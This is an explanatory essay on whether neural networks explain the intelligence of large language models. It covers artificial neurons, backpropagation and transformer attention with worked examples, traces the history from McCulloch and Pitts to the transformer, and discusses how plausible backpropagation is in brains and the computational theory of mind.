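# Do neural networks explain the intelligence of large language models?

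## What a neural network and a language model are, and what the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, connected so that the outputs of some units are inputs to others. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines its strength. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

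The units derive from mathematical models of nerve cells that date back to 1943, which is why the networks are called "neural". This history might suggest that language models can answer questions and write programs because they are neural networks, and perhaps because they work somewhat as brains do. Whether this explains anything depends on what happens inside the networks.

### Neurons, weights and layers

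A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, many of them on branching fibres called dendrites. In the textbook account, these signals add up, and the cell sends out an electrical pulse if the voltage at the start of its output fibre crosses a threshold. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) summarises this account and then complicates it. Neurons in the central nervous system typically have thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, so most single synapses contribute little.

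The artificial neuron keeps the adding and the threshold and drops nearly everything else. It computes

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, which shifts the threshold, and f is a fixed function. The output y is the neuron's activation. In the simplest case, f is a step function, which gives 1 when the sum is above zero and 0 when it is below. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a neuron that computes the logical operation AND, with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the neuron outputs 1. If only one input is 1, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0.

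No choice of weights lets a single neuron of this type compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but three neurons in two layers can compute it. One neuron computes OR (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5), another computes AND as above, and both feed into a third neuron with weight 1 on the OR, weight −1 on the AND and a bias of −0.5. When exactly one input is 1, the third neuron's sum is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it outputs 1. When both are 1, the sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. The OR and AND neurons form a hidden layer, whose outputs are neither the network's input nor its final answer.

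Larger networks repeat the pattern. In the basic design, every neuron takes in the activations of all neurons in the previous layer, so the weights between two layers form a matrix, or table of numbers. Mathematicians have proved that a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. But it may need an impractical number of neurons, and in practice adding layers is far more efficient.

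### How training sets the weights

Nobody knows how to choose good weights by hand for a network with billions of them. Training therefore starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

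A two-step chain from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows the arithmetic: z = 3x + 1, followed by a loss L = z². Here x is the number to adjust. If x starts at 1, then z = 4 and L = 16. At that point z changes 3 times as fast as x, and L changes 2z = 8 times as fast as z, so L changes 3 × 8 = 24 times as fast as x. Lowering x therefore lowers L. Reducing x by 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 brings it to 0.76, and the loss drops to about 10.8.

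Multiplying rates of change along a chain is the chain rule of calculus, and backpropagation is an efficient way of applying it to a whole network. The network first runs forward and stores its activations. The algorithm then computes an error signal for each output neuron and works backwards, layer by layer. As *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes the step, a neuron's error signal collects the error signals of the next layer, each in proportion to the strength of the connection, and scales the total by how sensitive the neuron's own output was. The gradient for any one weight is then a product: the error signal at the receiving end times the activation at the sending end. (A step function is flat almost everywhere and would make these products zero. Trained networks use functions with a usable slope, such as the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive sums through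 unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.)

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that as this procedure adjusted the weights, the hidden units came to represent important features of the task, although the training signal concerned only the output. A trained network thus has internal structure that nobody designed, and researchers would have to study the network to find it.

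### Next-token prediction and further training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

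In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use enormous amounts of text. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 7.1 trillion tokens in which the loss fell to roughly 1.7. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 per cent for the correct token, which is better than it sounds because most sentences can continue in many ways. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of openly released models, some of which were trained on about 22 trillion tokens.

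Lowering the loss on text about geography favours weights that encode information about geography, and the same is true of arithmetic and program code. The weights can encode this information as rules, memorised cases or a mixture of both, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how developers usually fix this. They first apply supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training, but on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Then they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When this relies on human feedback, the scores come from a separate reward model, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains.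 Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning and the use of software tools.

Language models are often called "just next-token predictors." That description is accurate about the form of their output and about pre-training, but less accurate about a finished assistant, because during reinforcement learning a high score no longer depends on matching the next word of existing text.

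### One layer of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the standard 2017 version), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

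Both parts work by addition. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the running total as a shared communication channel, the residual stream. Every part of every layer reads from it, in the sense of taking the current vectors as input, and writes to it by adding its output. At any depth the stream therefore equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that earlier parts have added.

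Attention begins with three weight matrices, which turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and dₖ is the length of a key. Take the three tokens "Maria", "lost" and "her", and follow the last one. Suppose that the query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Multiply it entry by entry with each key and add up the products to get a score, then divide by √4 = 2. Softmax raises the number e to each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With invented numbers:

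| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Attention weight | Value (first two numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The output for "her" is the average of the values under these weights, about (7.14, 1.39), and most of it comes from "Maria". Attention weights change with every text, unlike the connection weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The model masks later tokens, so "lost" can draw only on "Maria" and itself, while "her", the last token, can draw on all three. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it was supposed to predict.

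The model then adds this output to the stream, after passing it through one more matrix that this example leaves out. If the first two numbers at "her" were (1, 1), they become (8.14, 2.39). The MLP comes next, and it consists of artificial neurons of the kind described above. One of them might have weights 1 and −1 on those two numbers, a bias of −4 and ReLU as its function. Its sum is 8.14 − 2.39 − 4 = 1.75, so it is active and adds some multiple of 1.75 to the stream. Before the attention step, the sum would have been 1 − 1 − 4 = −4 and the neuron would have stayed at 0, so it is active at "her" only because attention added information from "Maria".

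Real layers do this many times over. In the standard model of 2017, each attention part ran eight sets of queries, keys and values, known as heads, side by side, and each MLP had 2,048 hidden neurons. Since everything passes through the stream, parts in different layers can combine. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a head in one layer writing a result that a head in the next layer reads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a layer doesn't have to rebuild what earlier layers computed, because adding to the stream preserves it. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax turn the vector at the last position into the probabilities for the next token.

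### Three questions under one heading

Someone who asks whether neural networks explain the intelligence of language models may want to know whether simply being a neural network accounts for a model's abilities. They may instead be asking about the particular mechanisms that researchers have found inside trained models. They may also want to know whether language models explain human intelligence.

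The fact that a language model is a neural network explains little about its intelligence. A transformer with random weights has the same neurons, layers and attention heads as a trained one, but it produces gibberish. The theorem about hidden layers weakens the explanation further, because if neural networks can approximate any continuous function, they can approximate useless ones too. Being a neural network therefore doesn't explain why a particular model computes the function it does. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but "not what they learn".

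A defender can add that the model can do sums because training by gradient descent, over trillions of tokens, favoured weights that predict the results of sums. This explains what caused the ability, but not how the weights produce the right digit. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the situation to growing tomatoes. A gardener can plant the seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

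Researchers who study mechanisms try to supply the missing part. Unlike neuroscientists, they can inspect every weight and every activation. Reading these numbers isn't enough to understand them, so researchers also change them, for example by copying activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. They have used this method to locate where a model stores certain facts. But Quanta Magazine also reports cases in which changing a different part of the model altered the same knowledge, and others in which the remaining parts took over the work of a part that researchers had switched off. Barez and colleagues consider this a general difficulty, because a real mechanism may be only one of several that produce the behaviour. Most current methods for tracing such mechanisms also explain the choice of only a single token, while an answer may contain hundreds. Deciding what a mechanism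 must show to count as an explanation is a task for philosophers of science as much as for engineers. On this evidence, if neural networks do explain the intelligence of large language models, researchers will probably have to establish this one ability at a time.

Explaining human intelligence also requires the premise that brains do something relevantly similar. The title of *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* proposes a link to people's memory for particular events. Comparing individual units gives the premise weak support. Stingl and colleagues' review describes how two inputs that are each too weak alone can together set off a spike within a dendrite, and how some dendritic branches respond more strongly when neighbouring synapses switch on in order from the tip towards the cell body. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological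 Intelligence* likewise contrasts the real neuron with the weighted sum and threshold of the artificial one. The premise could still be true, because several simple units can together do what one cannot, as in the "exclusive or" network. But any likeness would have to lie in the larger organisation, and only evidence about brains could establish it.

Answering yes to any one of these questions leaves the other two open. If researchers worked out exactly how a model adds two numbers, they would have explained its addition by its particular weights. That would not support the idea that being a network is enough, and people might still add in another way. A model's activations could also match brain recordings very closely while nobody knew how either system produced a sentence. And if brains and language models shared a general principle, such as learning by adjusting connections, that principle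 would also apply to many networks that cannot produce a sentence.

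## From the artificial neuron of 1943 to the transformer

The first artificial neurons were descriptions of nerve cells, which supports the usual view that neuroscience gave AI its start. But several later inventions behind language models came from people who were trying to improve language software, not explain the brain. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) discusses how far the two fields have since moved apart. It is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford.

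Connectionism is the view that thinking is best explained by networks of simple units whose connections are learned. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) quotes Margaret Boden's history of the field, which traces the general idea to David Hartley's theory of association in the 1740s, two centuries before the mathematics was developed.

### Nerve cells as logic

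Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts was a logician of about 20. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false. They assumed five things about the nervous system:

- A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
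- A neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short period. This number doesn't depend on the neuron's earlier activity or on where the synapses sit.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at synapses.
- One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop a neuron from firing.
- The structure of the network doesn't change.

These are simplifications of living tissue. For instance, McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a synapse's position on the neuron does not matter, which ruled out the computation inside dendrites that Stingl and colleagues describe.

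They demonstrated the method on an illusion. When a cold object touches the skin for a moment, people feel heat, but when it stays longer they feel only cold. Write C(t) for "the cold receptor fires at step t" and H(t) for the same statement about the heat receptor. Two further neurons, one for each sensation, then need to follow these rules:

Heat(t) = H(t − 1) or [C(t − 3) and not C(t − 2)]

Cold(t) = C(t − 2) and C(t − 1)

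If the object touches the skin at step 1 only, C(1) is true and C(2) is false, so the heat neuron fires at step 4 and the cold neuron never fires. If the object is still there at step 2, C(1) and C(2) are both true, so the cold neuron fires at step 3 and the heat neuron does not fire at step 4.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network without loops can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over inputs at fixed earlier times, as long as the combination is false when no input has fired. A network with loops can also keep a trace of events from indefinitely long ago, because activity can circulate in it.

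McCulloch and Pitts knew that brains learn, though their 1943 network doesn't. They proved that a fixed network with loops can reproduce the behaviour of one whose synapses change, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought real learning was a lasting physical change that could survive sleep, convulsions and coma.

They also pointed out that different networks can produce the same behaviour, including the heat illusion, so a psychiatrist cannot infer from a patient's behaviour which network the patient has. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty for language models.

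Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) says McCulloch and Pitts laid the foundation of artificial intelligence by accident, while trying to explain the nervous system. That seems fair, because their 1943 paper doesn't propose building a thinking machine, although it does mention that a network with a tape attached can compute whatever Turing's abstract computer can.

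### Hebb's rule and Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Donald Hebb supplied a mechanism for learning. Hebb (1949) proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Donald Olding Hebb* sums up the consequence: connections that are in frequent use become stronger and faster. Hebb put the rule in words, and later modellers usually write it as

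change in w = η · x · y

where x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, five occasions on which both cells fire (x = y = 1) raise the weight by 0.5. The rule is local, because everything it needs is present at the synapse. But it has two weaknesses. If activities are never negative, weights can only grow, and the rule strengthens wrong responses as readily as right ones.

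Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, turned such ideas into a system that he could analyse and simulate. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described it as a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". Both descriptions fit the whole project. He called the perceptron an "automaton" in the title of a 1957 report (listed in Nagy, 2011), while the title of the 1958 article ends with the words "in the brain". Elsewhere he wrote that the machine had come out of a search for the physical mechanisms of human experience and intelligence. *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962) is subtitled "Perceptrons and the Theory of Brain Mechanisms". His Cognitive Systems Research Program mainly studied models of the central nervous system, although one of its reports includes a pilot study on sorting photographs from particle physics.

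Rosenblatt objected to the logical networks that followed McCulloch and Pitts because those networks needed exact wiring. Brains differ from one individual to the next, and he assumed that most of their important connections are random at birth. He therefore used probability theory instead of logic. In a simple perceptron, points on an artificial retina connect at random to a set of association units, each of which fires if its summed input reaches a threshold. The association units feed response units, and each response unit inhibits the association units that don't feed it, so one response suppresses the others.

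Learning changes the "value" of an association unit, meaning how effective its output is. Rosenblatt compared several rules for this. In one, every active unit gains value and keeps it. In another, active units gain value at the expense of inactive ones, as if cells were competing for nutrients, which keeps the total constant and prevents endless growth. A further version lets units lose value as well as gain it, so an experimenter can reward and punish the machine. Rosenblatt noted that a more biologically plausible variant, in which each association unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, was less efficient, so realism and performance were already in conflict in 1958.

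Rosenblatt wanted his theory to explain behaviour. Psychologists of the time fitted equations to one set of learning curves and used them to predict others. Rosenblatt instead derived learning curves from six physical quantities, such as the number of excitatory connections per association unit and the units' threshold, which one could in principle measure without observing behaviour. If a predicted curve was wrong, nobody could adjust the constants to make it fit. He also deduced that memory in such a system is distributed, so removing some association units would hardly affect any single memory but would slightly weaken all of them.

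The evidence for Rosenblatt's theory was limited to mathematical derivations and simulations on an IBM 704 computer, with no measurements from a brain. He called the theory too primitive to be a full rival to existing theories of human learning. He wrote that the perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right, but that an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult because it depends on a relation between two things. He thought that speech and thinking would need a system more advanced in principle.

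### What a single unit can learn

Textbooks present a simpler perceptron than Rosenblatt's, with no random layer and no feedback. It is one artificial neuron with adjustable weights, and its learning rule compares the output y with the correct answer t:

change in wᵢ = η · (t − y) · xᵢ

change in b = η · (t − y)

If the output is right, t − y is 0 and nothing changes. If the neuron doesn't fire when it should, the rule raises the bias and the weights of the active inputs. If it fires when it shouldn't, the rule lowers them.

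Take the logical operation OR, which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. Start with both weights and the bias at 0, set η to 1, and let the neuron output 1 only when its sum is above 0. Present the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in that order, again and again. The neuron makes four mistakes before it has learned the task:

| Input | Sum | Output | Correct answer | w₁, w₂ and b after correction |
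|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

With the final weights, the sums for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. All four outputs are correct, so the rule makes no more changes. Mathematicians proved around 1960 that the rule always stops after a finite number of corrections if some set of weights solves the task.

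For "exclusive or" (XOR), no such set exists. The neuron would have to output 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), which requires

b ≤ 0

w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + b > 0

w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is at most 0, w₁ + w₂ + b must be above 0, which contradicts the last inequality. However long training lasts, the rule will keep correcting one case and getting another wrong.

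Many people associate this result with *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Their main theorems are harder and concern a different machine, in which a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in an image, feeds one trained neuron. They proved that this machine cannot tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one detector connects to every point. They also proved that to judge whether a figure is in one piece, the machine needs detectors with more connections as the image grows.

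Minsky and Papert suspected that adding trained layers would be fruitless, but this was an intuition, and they did not prove that networks with several trained layers have these limits. A small hidden layer is enough to compute XOR. A single trained neuron can also compute it if a fixed detector provides a third input that is 1 only when both other inputs are 1. The neuron then needs weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5, for example.

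The main obstacle was training, because the perceptron rule requires a correct output for every neuron it adjusts, and nobody can say what the correct output of a hidden neuron is. Work on neural networks declined in the 1970s. Many people blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for this, but Minsky and Papert later blamed the lack of a better learning rule.

### From family trees to the next word

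Backpropagation removed the obstacle. Others had worked out the method earlier, but the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed what it could do for hidden neurons. Its formula for a single weight looks much like its predecessors:

| Rule | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Hebb | η · x · y |
| Perceptron | η · x · (t − y) |
| Backpropagation | η · x · δ |

Hebb's rule, the perceptron rule and backpropagation all calculate the change in a weight by multiplying the sending neuron's activity x by a quantity that belongs to the receiving neuron. In Hebb's rule, this quantity is the receiving neuron's own activity. In the perceptron rule, it is the difference between that activity and a known target. In backpropagation, it is the error signal δ, with its sign chosen so that the change lowers the loss. Because δ comes from later layers, a hidden neuron no longer needs a target of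 its own.

One demonstration in the 1986 paper resembles a small language model. Hinton's family-tree network learned facts about two families of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. Each fact had three terms, such as Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer, and the network had to produce the third from the first two. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that two people were related or similar. The network had to encode each person in a layer of only six hidden units.

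After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network answered the other four correctly. One of the six units distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. These features developed because they helped to predict the third term, and they let the network apply what it had learned about one person to another. Four test cases are very few, and the network was given the relation as an input, whereas Rosenblatt's machine would have had to find it in a picture. Still, the network learned something about relationships, the area where Rosenblatt had located the perceptron's limit.

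The family-tree network could not handle sequences that unfold over time, as sentences do. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman added a loop that copied the hidden layer's activations after each word and fed them back in with the next, so the network's response could depend on earlier words. He trained it to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from a vocabulary of 29. When he grouped the words by the hidden activations they produced, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Elman studied human language and wanted to know how much grammar a learner could pick up from word order alone.

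In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues published a neural language model that estimated the probability of the next word. Speech recognition and translation software needed this probability, and standard programs estimated it by counting short sequences of words in a collection of text, but most sequences never occur in the collection, however large it is. Bengio's network learned a vector for every word, as Hinton's had for every person, and computed the next word's probability from the vectors of the preceding words. After training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", it could give a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room", because similar words had similar vectors.

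On a collection of about 1.2 million words, the best counting model had a perplexity of 312, meaning its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 312 equally likely words. Combining the neural network with a counting model reduced the perplexity to 252.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, was designed entirely for engineering reasons. Networks with loops, like Elman's, must process a sentence one word at a time, so they cannot do the calculations for different words in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues removed the loop, arguably the most brain-like part of Elman's design, because it was slow. They used attention alone to carry information between words, whereas earlier translation networks had used it in addition to the loop. They justified the design by its translation quality and training speed. The larger version took three and a half days to train on eight processors.

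Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, attributes the success of modern networks to better training techniques, much larger datasets, more computing power and designs such as attention, none of which is a discovery about the brain.

### What language models kept and what they lack

Two ideas run through most of this history. Units add up weighted inputs, and a system stores what it has learned in a large number of connections, with no separate entry for each fact. Other properties came and went:

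| Property | Network of 1943 | Perceptron of 1958 | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none firing | Yes | Yes, in the main analysis | No, activations are graded numbers |
| Learning | Only through an equivalent fixed network | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback loops | Yes | Yes, from responses to association units | None between its layers |
| Delays between neurons | Yes, in whole steps | Not in the main analysis | No |
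| What drives learning | Nothing | A unit's own activity, in some versions with reward or punishment | An error that training carries back through every layer |

Real neurons communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter. One can read an artificial neuron's activation as an average firing rate, but that reading discards the timing. The brain also has many types of cell, while every neuron in a transformer's MLP applies the same function. Standard language models have no direct counterpart to neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole populations of neurons in the brain respond and learn. Most of these properties were absent from the models from the start, rather than rejected after developers had tested each one and found it useless.

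A language model feeds its own output back in as input when it generates text. Within a single pass through the network, though, activity moves only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas areas of the brain's cortex that process later stages of perception send many connections back to earlier ones.

There is some evidence that this difference matters. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration*, Tugsbayar et al. (2026) added feedback that turns the responses of earlier units up or down. The feedback made otherwise identical networks behave differently when they had to combine sights and sounds. The effect was clearest in a network with connections based on the human brain, which came to favour vision flexibly, similarly to people. This is a reason to include feedback in models of perception, but it doesn't show that a language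 model would gain from it.

Attention, by contrast, did not come from neuroscience. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that brain research has repeatedly helped AI, but he makes an exception for transformers. In the interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he said that they bear "very little resemblance to anything that I expect to find in the brain". This concession carries some weight because the opposite conclusion would have supported his argument. However, he was judging the transformer's design, and his judgement leaves open whether training produces something brain-like inside it.

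### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

Learned connections are the strongest point of likeness, so it matters whether brains and language models learn them in the same way. Suppose that a hidden neuron connects to two output neurons with weights of 0.5 and −2, and that the error signals at those outputs are 0.4 and 0.3. Leaving aside the neuron's own sensitivity, backpropagation gives it an error signal of

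0.5 × 0.4 + (−2) × 0.3 = −0.4

and uses this number to adjust the neuron's incoming connections. In a computer this is easy, because the program can look up any weight. In a brain, the strengths 0.5 and −2 would belong to synapses on other cells further along, and synapses of the usual kind transmit in one direction only. For the error to travel back, the brain would need a second set of connections with the same strengths, and something to keep the two sets equal as learning changed them. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

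Backpropagation also has other difficulties as a model of learning in the brain. It stores every activation from the forward pass until the error arrives, while real neurons go on responding to new input. The error can be positive or negative and must not disturb the activity it is meant to correct, but a neuron can send signals over long distances only as spikes. A language model's error also travels back through attention to earlier positions in the text, so a brain that learned this way would need exact records of its neurons' earlier activity. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that their procedure, in the form they gave it, was not a plausible model of learning in brains, and suggested looking for more plausible versions.

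Researchers have since proposed several. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the return weights with fixed random ones. If these were 0.7 and −0.1 in the example above, the hidden neuron would receive 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.25, which has the wrong sign. The networks still learned, because training changed the forward weights until the random signals pointed roughly the right way. Exact copies of the weights are therefore unnecessary, at least for small tasks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried this and related methods on a large set of photographs, and the methods performed far worse than backpropagation.

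In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and special neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate backpropagation with changes to each synapse that depend only on activity at that synapse. Benjamin Scellier and Bengio published a method called equilibrium propagation the same year. A network with loops first settles freely, then settles again while a weak force pushes its output towards the right answer, and each connection changes according to the difference between the two states. Other proposals put the error signal in a neuron's upper dendrites, separate from its ordinary input, which gives a role to the dendritic structure that the artificial neuron leaves out.

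All of these show that a brain could do something similar to backpropagation. Finding out whether any brain does requires experiments on living tissue. Hinton's own view has shifted. In 2020 he co-wrote a review arguing that the cortex might approximate backpropagation by using differences in neural activity. Two years later he wrote that backpropagation remained implausible as an account of the cortex, and proposed a method with two forward passes and no backward pass. On several small tasks it was slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly less well. In 2023 he suggested that digital models might have a better learning algorithm than people, since they hold far more knowledge in far fewer connections.

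### The argument from descent

One quick argument from this history is that a theory of the brain explains language models, because they descend from the perceptron, which was a model of the brain.

The claim about the perceptron is true of what Rosenblatt intended, but much less secure as a claim about what he achieved, because he never showed that brains work as his machine did. The claim about descent is also true if it means that later designs kept the weighted sums and trained connections of earlier ones. But the conclusion follows only if we also assume that whatever explains an ancestor explains its descendants.

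A machine's design can derive from a model of neurons without that model explaining what the machine does. In 1945 John von Neumann cited McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 work in his design for the EDVAC, an early electronic computer, and described its circuits in terms of their idealised neurons. Payroll software runs on computers descended from this design, but to explain why it deducts the right amount of tax, one has to look at the program rather than a theory of nerve cells.

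For language models, the premise fails at specific points. Even advocates of their learning rule considered it unrealistic for brains. Their mechanism for moving information between words came from translation research, and their knowledge came from trillions of tokens of text. What remains from 1958 is also present in an untrained transformer, which produces gibberish. Guest and Martin describe a related break between classical connectionism, before about 2010, and a modern connectionism with different goals, mechanisms and scientific questions. They also distinguish using a network as a scientific model of the brain from using it as an engineering tool. People can switch a network from one use to the other without changing its weights, so we can't tell from its original purpose what it explains now.

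Hinton has made a better version of the argument in recent lectures. He traces language models to his family-tree network instead of the perceptron, and points out that he designed that network as a theory of how people understand the meanings of words. According to the theory, a word's meaning is a set of learned features, and understanding consists of these features interacting to predict what comes next. He considers language models the best available account of how people understand language.

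This improves on the simple argument because it rests on a specific feature that the transformer inherited. Word vectors did pass from the family trees model through Bengio's model into the transformer, and they account for part of what the transformer can do. It also fits with Hinton's doubts about backpropagation, since two systems could learn similar features in different ways. But the theory explains language models only if it correctly describes what their vectors do, which researchers can check by studying the models alone. Whether the theory is also true of people is a separate question, and the fact that it was conceived with people in mind is not evidence for it.

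James McClelland, who worked with Rumelhart on the connectionist revival of the 1980s, is more reserved. In 2020 he and four colleagues argued that neural language models share important principles with human language processing, such as learned connections and sensitivity to context. They also argued that human language understanding is part of a larger system that represents objects and situations and can store a new experience quickly. On this view, language models are based on only part of a theory of the mind. Millière leaves open whether the mechanisms of modern networks resemble those of human cognition.

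The argument from descent is still useful, but only as a source of hypotheses. Rosenblatt was thinking about brains when he proposed that memory is spread over many connections, and his idea is a good guide to what one might find in a language model. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found a real and growing connection between the two fields. But citations show where researchers get their ideas, and an idea from neuroscience can work in a machine for reasons unrelated to neurons. Conversely, if brains turned out to do something similar to attention, the similarity would be real even though nobody copied attention from a brain.

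## Does computation explain cognition?

According to the computational theory of mind, cognition is computation, and the brain is only one of the physical systems that can perform it. If that is true, it hardly matters that a language model runs on silicon. Brains and language models would be alike in an important way, whatever their histories, if thinking were a form of computation that both perform.

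### What it takes to compute something

A computation follows rules that fix what happens next: given the present state and the present input, they determine the next state and the output. Adding two prices on paper is a familiar case. To add 47 and 38, a shopper works from right to left, and at every column she either has a 1 to carry or doesn't. She starts with nothing to carry. Since 7 + 8 = 15, she writes 5 and now has a 1 to carry. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so she writes 8, and the answer is 85. If a and b are the digits in a column, her rules are:

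| State | What she writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to carry | Last digit of a + b | 1 to carry if a + b is 10 or more, otherwise nothing |
| 1 to carry | Last digit of a + b + 1 | 1 to carry if a + b + 1 is 10 or more, otherwise nothing |

Mathematicians call a scheme like this, with a limited number of states, a finite-state automaton. This one has two states and 100 possible pairs of digits, so its rules cover 200 cases.

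The rules are abstract, so a physical system has to carry them out, or "implement" them. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes that a system implements a computation if its physical states correspond to the abstract states and cause one another in the way the rules describe. In a mechanical adding machine, a raised lever might represent "1 to carry", and it must then make the next wheel turn one notch further. The correspondence must hold for all 200 cases, including those that never come up.

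This definition does not mention prices, or even numbers. Chalmers leaves meaning out on purpose because he thinks it is too poorly understood to serve as a foundation. By contrast, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that there is no computation without representation.

### Functionalism and Marr's three levels

Functionalism is the view that what makes a state a belief, a memory or a pain is its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. In column addition, having a 1 to carry is such a state. A column total of 10 or more produces it, and it adds 1 to the next column. A raised lever, a pencilled digit and a voltage can all fill that role. Functionalists think that pain, similarly, is very roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop.

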